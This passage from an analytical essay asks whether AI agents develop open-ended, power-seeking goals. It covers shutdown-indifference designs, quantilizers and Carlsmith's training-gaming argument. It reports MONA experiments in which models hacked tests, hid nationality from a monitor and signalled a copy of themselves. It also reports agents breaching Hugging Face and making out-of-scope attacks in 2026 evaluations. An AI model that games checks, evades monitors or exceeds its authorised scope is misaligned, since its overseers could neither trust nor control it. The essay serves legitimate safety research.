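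Gallow's results are less comforting than they may sound. If a superintelligence with random desires had an even chance of choosing to disempower humanity, no one should build it. Gallow also proves that an agent choosing among three options has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing each one, provided that its desires are random and can concern how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes a similar point about his own results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), where he says that an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

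Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival often increases power, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Free information also increases power, since an agent can always ignore it.

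Most real choices add some options and remove others, and it may then be impossible to say which position has more power. Tarsney proves this with a choice, shown here for four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

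| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. An agent that finds most outcomes good chooses the first position, because it can avoid the bad outcome there, but an agent that finds most outcomes bad chooses the second.

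A bounded task usually makes an agent resemble the one in the top row. Once the paperclips exist or the bug is fixed, nearly every outcome for the rest of the world is equally good by the agent's standard. Such an agent has reason to guard against the few outcomes in which the job fails, but has little use for the ability to bring about extraordinary ones.

Tarsney thinks his results are most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any goal would make such power attractive. The exception, which matters a great deal for bounded goals, is when the agent can already expect a very good result or would have to give up too much to pursue that power.

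Suppose an agent has a 99.9 percent chance of finishing its task by ordinary means. It could instead try to take control of everything that might interfere. Success would guarantee that the task gets done, but if the attempt failed, people would switch the agent off and the task would fail. The attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 99.9 percent. Now suppose the agent has an open-ended goal, such as revenue, and control would multiply its earnings a thousandfold. The attempt would then be worthwhile at any chance above 0.1 percent. An open-ended goal could therefore justify the attempt at much lower odds than a bounded goal that the agent can easily achieve.

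This is a strong reason to prefer bounded goals, but it has limits. If the agent had only a 40 percent chance of completing the task, trying to gain control would be worthwhile with just over a 40 percent chance of success. Even if the agent were 99.9 percent likely to complete the task, a quiet action with almost no risk, such as copying itself to another computer, could still be worthwhile. And a superintelligence might become capable enough to have a better than 99.9 percent chance of gaining control.

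The size of the incentive matters as well as its direction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which may seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, partly because they place some value on people elsewhere. Tarsney adds that power needn't come at anyone's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and refuse to give way. A bounded task makes this less likely because it leaves most of the world to other people, but someone who tries to stop the task halfway through is still in the agent's way.

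### Choosing at random from the better plans

A satisficer's designers don't specify how it should choose among acceptable plans. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, which has a rule for choosing. It starts with a base distribution, which assigns each available action a probability, such as the probability that a human worker would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

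With q = 1, the system imitates the worker. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the best 1 percent of what the worker might do. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

The design comes with a guarantee. The quantilizer discards most actions, and the probability of any action it keeps rises by a factor of at most 1/q. The same limit therefore applies to the expected amount of any harm, provided that we measure the harm as a cost that is never negative:

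expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost for the base distribution

Suppose the worker's actions cause an average of $2 of unnoticed damage per task. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's average can't exceed $200. If the worker has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. The bound also limits the chance of rewriting the system as a maximiser, since a human worker would hardly ever do that. Most usefully, it applies to harms that nobody has thought of. A designer who penalises the paperclip counter for its actions has to list the kinds of damage and set a penalty for each, but the designer of a quantilizer needs only a base distribution of actions that seldom cause damage.

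A hundredfold increase may still be too much. Over 1,000 separate tasks, a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per task gives nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one. The increase also compounds if the system chooses each step of a plan separately. Two consecutive choices at q = 0.01 could make a harmful pair of actions 10,000 times as likely, so having the system choose a whole plan at once is safer.

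The bound applies to success as well. If a worker finds a brilliant solution once in 500 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could find one up to a fifth of the time. If people would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, the same quantilizer would find one at most once in 10 million. A quantilizer could therefore be very useful for doing ordinary work as well as people do it on their best days. It is much less promising for work that no human could do, which is the main reason anyone would want a superintelligence.

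Designers could use a more capable AI as the base distribution, for example by asking a language model for 100 answers and keeping the best. The same mathematical limit applies, since drawing 100 answers can make any particular answer at most 100 times as likely. But the guarantee depends on how safe the model's answers are to begin with. If the model had an open-ended goal and often proposed plans that served it, choosing the best of its plans would offer little protection.

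### Agents that have no preference about when they stop

A system working toward a goal may resist shutdown because it could achieve more, or make success more certain, by staying on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes addressing this by training agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of events until shutdown.

Suppose Thornley's agent collects coins and may run for five steps or ten. It prefers three coins to two in a five-step run, and six coins to five in a ten-step run. But it has no preference between three coins in five steps and six in ten. This differs from judging the two equally good, because an agent that did so would prefer the longer run if it yielded a seventh coin. Thornley's agent would still have no preference.

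The agent therefore has no reason to pay for a longer run. If bribing someone to leave it on cost one coin, the agent would end up with one coin fewer whether the run lasted five steps or ten. It prefers more coins at each length, so it considers the bribe a waste. The argument requires the agent to refuse to give up coins just to change how likely each length is, which Thornley treats as a natural addition to the basic design. An agent that could prevent shutdown without giving up coins might still do so by chance, and its designers would have to train it not to.

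Thornley and several colleagues tested a training method in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Each agent played the same world many times. Its reward for each run was the number of coins it collected as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and they reduced this reward if the agent had often chosen that length before. An agent does best by varying the length of its runs and collecting as many coins as it can in each.

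The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, whereas agents with ordinary rewards settled on one length. This shows that a developer can train this pattern into a very simple system without making it much worse at its job. But in a world this small, an agent doesn't need a plan to avoid shutdown, and there is nobody for it to deceive or persuade.

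Thornley's design also leaves the goal open-ended. An agent that prefers more coins in a ten-step run may take them from someone else if doing so doesn't shorten the run. A developer would still need a capped reward, a penalty for damage or a quantilizer to limit what the agent did before it stopped. Each of these methods works only if the trained system has the preferences its designer intended.

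## Whether training for hard tasks produces open-ended goals

Some writers expect that training an AI for hard enough tasks will give it open-ended goals, even if every training task was bounded. One long-standing argument for this comes from rational choice theory.

### Does consistent choice require a goal?

Suppose an agent holds a concert ticket for Friday. It would pay $1 to swap it for Saturday, another $1 to swap Saturday for Sunday, and another to swap Sunday for Friday. After three swaps it has the ticket it started with and $3 less, and a seller could repeat this all day. The agent avoids the trap if its preferences are transitive, which means that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Theorists usually add completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern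 proved that an agent that meets these conditions, and two more about gambles, acts as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility:

U(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

Many writers on AI risk concluded from this that a capable AI will come to act like a utility maximiser. They reasoned that training and competition will remove any habit that makes it waste money.

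Even if that is right, the utility function could be bounded. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to every outcome in which a bug is fixed and 0 to every other outcome meets all of the conditions. These conditions require an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other, which is possible even if the agent cares about very little.

Rohin Shah, now a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected more generally in 2018 that the theorem rules out no behaviour until someone specifies what the agent has preferences about. A robot that only twitches is maximising a utility function that gives 1 to its exact history of twitches and 0 to every other history. Even the ticket buyer is consistent if it enjoys swapping tickets and thinks each swap is worth a dollar. To conclude that a consistent agent will reshape the world, we have to assume that it cares about some fairly simple feature of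 the world, such as how much money it has. This may well be true of an AI trained to make money, but then the training is the main reason to expect it, and the theorem adds little.

Thornley, whose coin-collecting agents have no preference between shorter and longer runs, argued in 2023 that the theorems don't show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or accept needless losses. He disputed the need for completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in London and a job in Paris, and would still have none if the London job paid $1,000 a year more. They could give up the better-paid London job for the Paris job, then give up the Paris job for the London job at the original salary, and so lose $1,000 a year. They can avoid this loss, without ranking the London and Paris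 jobs, by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down.

An agent needs a good memory to follow the rule. Over a long series of choices, its past refusals might also limit its options so much that it behaves much like an agent with a complete ranking. Still, Thornley's reply rebuts the claim that every capable agent must end up with a single scale of value. This matters for his shutdown proposal, which depends on an agent keeping the gaps in its preferences as it becomes more capable.

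### Wanting things in order to finish

Nate Soares offered a different argument in 2023, based on the nature of long tasks. He claimed that an AI able to carry them out will also want things. Here, an AI "wants" something if it keeps finding ways toward it when obstacles appear, whether or not it feels anything.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its records to a new system, a job that would take a person three weeks. Passwords expire, half the files turn out to be in an old format, and a supplier stops answering emails. Nobody could have listed all of these problems in advance, so to finish the job the agent must notice each one and find a way around it. Soares calls this behavior "wanting". He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at such work without having more wants.

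Much of this follows from Soares's definition, so it is hard to dispute but limited in what it can tell us. The agent might still want the records moved and want nothing afterwards. Soares worried that an AI could end up pursuing something its trainers never intended, but that needs a further argument about training.

Some critics doubted that the persistence would be in the model itself. Programmers often run a language model inside a loop that tells it to make a plan, criticise the plan, carry out a step, summarise the result and start again. The model answers one request at a time, and the program keeps it working on the task. On this view, AI could write novels with careful foreshadowing and still have no goals that carried over between situations. The discussion stalled on how to measure whether such an AI was still "tool-like".

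The objection fitted the agents of 2023 well, but it has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown, because developers can reward the model itself for finishing a long task. A model trained this way may keep trying without a surrounding program that tells it to. Its persistence would also be harder to remove, since a trained network is much harder to edit than a program.

### Goals that outlast the episode

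In a 2023 report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith distinguished goals that concern only what happens within a training episode from goals that extend beyond it. He thought episodic training could produce either kind.

Suppose a model is trained to run a simulated shop for 30 days, with a reward equal to the shop's profit over that time. It could learn the goal of making as much profit as possible by day 30, or the goal of keeping the shop prosperous indefinitely. For most of the month, both goals lead to the same actions, since a shop that is doing well on day 20 serves either one. On day 29, a model with the first goal stops buying stock, while a model with the second orders more for the following week and loses some of its reward. Training then pushes the second model toward a goal that covers only the 30 days.

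But training favors the short-term goal over the long-term one only where the two lead to different actions. If a model writes code and the episode ends when the code passes its tests, caring about next week may hardly ever lower its reward. Carlsmith also points out that a goal has no time limit unless something adds one. "A prosperous shop" is a simpler idea than "a prosperous shop until the end of day 30", so training might produce it first.

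The problem could be worse if the model understands its situation. A model that wants the shop to prosper indefinitely, and knows that a low score will lead training to change its goals, has a reason to stop buying stock on day 29, as the other model does. It then scores just as high, so training has no low score to correct. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 percent that a capable, goal-directed model trained with ordinary methods would do roughly this, performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

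Developers can work against this by creating many situations in which pursuing long-term gains lowers reward, and by doing so early, before a model understands enough about training to hide a preference. They must also correctly identify when an episode ends. If a chatbot's answers today affect which customers return next month, and next month's ratings go into its training, then training rewards effects that last a month, even if the developers think of each conversation as a separate episode.

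### Keeping optimisation short-sighted

A more direct approach is to stop training from rewarding long plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, test a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA leaves out the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action looks:

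Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The first half of the method is equivalent to setting the discount factor, γ, to zero. The second half lets the agent learn useful long plans, as long as an overseer, either a person or another AI, can see in advance why each step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective an agent has no incentive to control its later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

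The researchers looked for cheating that takes at least two steps. In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward and wrote better code. The researchers trained each version ten times. The training wasn't entirely typical, because the model was already too good at these problems to leave room for improvement, so they had to prompt it to start out as a bad programmer.

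In the second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The data was biased so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same finances as worrying. It scored higher than a model that ignored nationality could have, and almost never triggered the monitor. The MONA model scored about as well as the finances alone allowed.

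The third was a grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then collected the reward twice. The short-sighted agent pushed one block into the hole, as intended.

The cheating came back when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the overseer let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and based its approval on the outcome, and the model learned to send signals to the copy. An overseer therefore has to judge a plan before seeing what it achieves, which means giving up strategies that work for reasons nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder until they saw the rest of the game. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, since the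 risks it addresses aren't yet large enough to justify losing such strategies.

MONA removes a pressure toward far-sighted behaviour but doesn't necessarily remove far-sighted goals. Farquhar and colleagues mention that a model could still pursue long-term plans because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in its training. The experiments on language tasks also had only two steps. Still, the experiments show that how far ahead an agent plans depends partly on a choice developers make, and not only on the difficulty of its work. Developers who make the safer choice may have to accept worse results on long tasks than ordinary training would produce.

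### How hard models pursue the goals they are given

Researchers have begun to measure some of the properties in these arguments. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal in its prompt. They compared its result with what it would get by acting at random and by making full use of the abilities it showed on smaller tasks:

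goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model would reach 17 if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can. If it builds a 16-centimetre tower, it scores 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does its best.

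The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks, running each task 30 times. Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

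This is evidence against the picture of AI as a relentless optimiser, though it describes models from early 2025. The researchers left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because those models kept making up the results of their actions. A later study of a single agent, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract the agent, but it did well on tasks that required an intermediate goal.

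A higher score also would not mean that a goal was open-ended. An agent that measures every block 50 times, builds the tallest possible tower and stops is completely goal-directed, but its task is bounded. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that goals learned in training, such as keeping answers short, may compete with it.

### Whether models have preferences of their own

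To find goals that no user supplied, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then tried to explain each model's choices with a single utility function. They assumed that the utility of every outcome has an average, μ, and some random variation, σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

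P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks x half the time. If they differ by exactly the amount under the fraction line, it picks x 84 percent of the time.

The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of sampled sets of three options showed circular preferences like the ticket buyer's. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models also objected more to future changes in their preferences, which fits the prediction that capable agents will protect their goals, but they were less in favour of gaining power by force. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "have already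 emerged in AIs".

Later experiments support parts of this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices are highly transitive. But the formula treats every inconsistency as random noise around one ranking, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that assumption. If a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, any theory of this type requires it to pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. All the models tested broke this rule more often than chance could explain, on every set of questions. A model can have few circular preferences and still fail this test, because the test also depends on how strong each preference is.

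The ranking also depends on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, some made with no context and others made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a shift of that size, a model that treats one life in one country as worth four in another might treat it as worth about ten when writing a news article. An agent with a fixed long-term goal should trade outcomes at the same rates whatever it is writing.

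To predict what an AI will do, it matters most whether the AI works for the outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the earlier result with seven models, whose fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome an entry was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

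The models didn't try harder for the outcomes they claimed to prefer, although they were able to write better. Urging them to make an effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, and attaching the prize to a harmful cause made it worse. So the judges could detect changes in quality, and the models did respond to some consequences.

This is strong evidence against treating a table of preferences as a list of goals. But it covers only how well a model writes. A model that doesn't write a better essay when lives depend on it might still favour its preferred outcome when choosing between actions. Even a stable preference that guided actions could be bounded, just as someone who prefers a parrot to a goldfish may be content with one parrot.

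### What happens on longer problems

An AI with a hidden goal should fail in a consistent direction, because its mistakes would tend to serve that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving models the same problem at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors all come from inconsistency scores 1.

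Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so they also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about as accurate.

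Model size had a less clear effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions became slightly less consistent or stayed about the same. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function, a simple version of pursuing a goal. Larger networks learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

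Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. Their inference depends partly on defining incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. That share can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose an older model has a total error of 20, including 5 from variance, and a newer model has a total error of 4, including 3 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 25 to 75 percent, even though the newer model is less erratic.

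Inconsistent errors also don't rule out a consistent aim. A weak chess player loses in a different way every game while always trying to win. The researchers needed something to measure errors against, so they used tasks with known correct answers. They acknowledge that these tasks were scored accurately, and worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. Finding hidden goals in open-ended work would require a different method.

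Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, came closer to testing whether a bounded goal stays bounded. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple balancing tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target despite random changes. It earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but once the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points per unit of distance. A model that was 30 units too high and consumed 5 more would earn 5 points and, if nothing else changed, lose 350. A second task had two such quantities. In the other two, the model harvested a renewable resource or divided its effort between two goals with diminishing returns.

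The models understood the tasks and often did well for tens of steps. Then, in many runs, they began increasing one quantity far beyond its target or neglecting one of the two goals, although they could see their points falling. Bostrom's critics thought this drift from a bounded goal to an unbounded one was unlikely, but it happened without any training on the tasks.

The models' goals probably didn't change. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier actions. Given a record in which it consumed 5, then 6, then 7, a model may continue with 8 because that fits the pattern. A system that keeps consuming does the same damage whether or not it has a goal of consuming more. Some failures went in the other direction, though. GPT-4o mini let the renewable resource grow to its maximum and then harvested too little of it. The models were also small, and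 the researchers identified many of the failures by reading through the records themselves.

The two studies may be describing the same behaviour, even though one found that failures become more random and the other found that they resemble runaway optimisation. In BioBlue the failures began at different steps and sometimes involved different quantities. Each run could look like the single-minded pursuit of something, while a comparison across runs would show a lot of variance, which is how Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence. If so, incoherent systems could still be harmful, though they would be less likely to pursue a plan patiently from one run to the next.

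### Bounded tasks, unbounded means

These experiments used models older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. By then, more capable agents had exceeded their scope (the actions and targets authorised for a task) in much more serious ways.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

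The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often something similar happened in a simulation, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity, so the figures don't show how often customers would encounter this.

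The newer model's rate is more than four times as high, but AISI counted completed attacks, which require ability as well as willingness. AISI would have found almost the same rates if both models had tried in 40 percent of runs, with Astra succeeding in 73 percent of its attempts and Sol in 16 percent. The newer model would then be better at exceeding its scope but no more inclined to do so. To separate ability from willingness, we would need to know how often each model tried.

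Neither case requires an open-ended goal. An agent that wants a good score on one evaluation has a reason to find out how the scorer works, but only until the evaluation ends. The agents did, however, go beyond the targets and methods they had permission to use. Training could easily produce this combination of a bounded goal and unrestricted means. If developers reward the result and don't notice or penalise how the agent got it, the agent learns that anything that improves the result is worth doing. Information and access are then useful for a small goal as well as a large one.

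METR's finding about motive fits this explanation, but it also fits a more worrying one. A model might have learned to want high scores in general, including in future evaluations. Such a model would also study the scorer, because what it learned could be useful again. Within a single evaluation, it would behave much like a model that cared only about the current score, for the same reason the two shopkeepers behave alike for most of the month.

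The two explanations predict different behaviour once the task is over. An agent with a bounded goal should stop when it has its score, and should change goals when it gets a different task. An agent with an open-ended goal would have a reason to leave itself notes, keep access that the task no longer requires, or work toward the same end during unrelated jobs. Testers could check for this by completing the task for the agent while it is partway through an attempt to exceed the task's scope. If the agent stops, the attempt was probably a means to the task. If it continues, it may have another goal, although it might also be repeating its recent actions, as the BioBlue models seem to have done.

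The difference affects what an operator can do. If agents exceed their scope only to finish a task, cancelling the task removes their reason to continue, and the operator can reduce the problem beforehand by restricting their access and penalising forbidden methods in training. Cancelling the task wouldn't remove an open-ended goal, and an agent with one might already have arranged to keep running somewhere else. Hugging Face, though, was broken into whichever kind of goal the agents had.

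## What developers are selling and what users let agents do

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test OpenAI had set. Over the same months, OpenAI and its competitors began selling the public persistent agents, which keep working after the customer logs off. These products, and how customers use them, give some evidence of which jobs people will hand over to a capable agent and which decisions they prefer to make themselves.

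### From single requests to standing jobs

OpenAI began offering teams shared agents in April 2026. According to *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), the agents run in the cloud and can keep working when their users aren't, within permissions that each organisation sets. In June, Anthropic released Claude Tag, which Quartz (2026) described as an agent that joins a company's Slack channels, monitors them and takes action on its own. Personal agents followed in the autumn. Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, OpenAI announced Dots on September 29, and Anthropic first previewed Claude Duet on October 21, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Google's equivalent is Gemini Spark.

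Users set the goals for all four products. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), for example, OpenAI tells customers that they set goals for Dots and define what the agents can do on their own. The products differ more in what they do between instructions and which actions they must ask about first. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes these limits for Spark and Muse, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* describes them for Duet.

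| | What it does without a new prompt | What needs the user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini Spark** | Keeps documents and calendars up to date under ongoing instructions | High-stakes actions, such as spending money or sending emails |
| **Muse** | Continues a task after the user closes the app | Steps that call for the user's decision |
| **Dots** | Read connected apps and save private notes | Any action the user has put in the "ask me" category |
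| **Claude Duet** | Monitors connected apps, sends a morning summary and flags urgent items | Sending messages, making payments, signing documents, deleting anything |

OpenAI's Dots have the least freedom when they choose their own work. When nobody has given a Dot a task, it looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. According to company help pages quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a Dot doing this research can read the apps its owner has connected and take notes, but it can't send messages, change content through those apps or control a browser. For other work, the owner can write Custom Rules. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes these as sorting actions into those a Dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take.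 Custom Rules can't loosen the limits on proactive research.

Even so, a large part of what these products offer is that the agent chooses what to work on. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that one early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and that his Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management professor Ethan Mollick says an agent found a wrong project number in a permit email he had sent to his town, and drafted a correction. He also says Muse noticed that one of his airline credits was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to request an extension.

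These examples are roughly what the economic argument for open-ended agents would lead us to expect, since an owner who has to think of every task soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Here the owner no longer has to think of the task, but still decides whether the agent carries it out. This decision takes much less time than Gwern Branwen's argument about human approval might suggest, because the owner reviews one finished invoice and not each step that went into it. The arrangement also depends on the owner being able to tell a good invoice from a bad one. A superintelligence might propose plans that no person could evaluate, and its owner would then have to approve them on trust.

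The user also decides when most of this work ends. OpenAI lets customers pause a Dot at any time, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). In December the company announced a screen that shows what a Dot is working on, what it is watching and what it has finished. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that customers will also be able to stop individual tasks from that screen. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop a Dot if it detects a safety problem.

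Claude Duet has a rule that bears more directly on bounded goals. The agent can report that it has finished a task, but only the user can mark the task complete. Bostrom's paperclip counter never stopped because it judged its own success and could always be a little more certain. If a person decides when the job is done, an agent that treats that decision as final gains nothing by checking further afterward. But an agent that cared about the decision itself would have a reason to persuade the person to make it sooner. Tasks also stay open if the user never marks them complete.

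### What the companies advertise

Most of the jobs OpenAI suggests for Dots have an end. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one Dot that looks for apartments within a budget, and another that notices a price cut on a television the user recently bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. These jobs may take weeks, but they end when the user signs a lease or gets the refund.

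One of the suggestions, unlike the others, includes an open-ended goal. A Dot can help someone build a website for a side business and then "keep looking for leads as your business grows". A growing business can nearly always use another lead (a possible customer). The goal is close to "keep our product's revenue growing", and OpenAI offers it to people on a $20-a-month plan.

OpenAI's example refutes the strongest version of the bounded forecast, at least if that forecast covers present-day systems and a stated goal is enough to make a system open-ended. It is little evidence for or against the weaker versions. A Dot that looks for leads may only run a few searches each morning, rather than try to get as many customers as possible by any available means. The example also doesn't show what goals, if any, the model has learned.

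Businesses may get something closer to Drexler's services. At the launch, OpenAI previewed specialist Dots, each with its own identity and login details, for a single defined job such as procurement or invoice processing. Riley reports that customers will start with small pilots in which OpenAI's engineers help define what each agent is responsible for. Companies already divide work this way, partly so they can tell who made a mistake. An agent with one job is also easier to audit than an ordinary Dot, which *Introducing dots* describes as "built to handle everything".

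The specialist and the ordinary Dot are essentially the same kind of machine, though. OpenAI limits the specialist through its instructions and permissions. Unlike the single-purpose services Drexler first described, a specialist Dot could take on a wider job as soon as its employer changed the settings.

### Asleep most of the day

In *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for programmers, Anthropic explains that an always-on agent spends most of its time asleep, using no computation, until an event wakes it, such as a message from another program or a scheduled time. The agent does what the event calls for, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run and says the cycle "repeats indefinitely".

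Five components around the model make this possible. An inbox holds events, timers start the agent at chosen times, a memory carries information from one run to the next, permissions determine what the agent may do, and an outbox delivers its work to the user. The inbox is a stored list to which every source adds its events, and a separate program takes them from the list. If emails reached the agent directly, two arriving at the same moment could start runs that interfered with each other, and a crash could lose an email.

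For example, a florist's agent might start running when a customer emails to ask for wedding flowers. It looks up the shop's prices in its memory, drafts a quote and asks the florist to approve it. It then saves a note that the customer should reply by Thursday, and stops running. On Thursday a timer starts it again. If the customer hasn't replied, it drafts a reminder, saves another note and stops again.

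Drexler could fairly claim this as an example of his model. Every run has a client, a job and an end. The florist can limit how long a run takes and how much it costs, and can read the record afterwards. No computation happens between runs, so nothing could be planning or wanting anything then.

People who expect open-ended agents could also cite it as evidence for their view. If the florist tells the agent to keep finding customers, the memory and the timers connect hundreds of short runs into one long effort. The agent might find a list of local wedding venues in the first run, write to ten of them in the second, and compare the replies in the third. Together, these bounded runs serve an open-ended goal. Carlsmith's automated chief executive spread such a goal across several systems, while here a single model pursues it over many runs.

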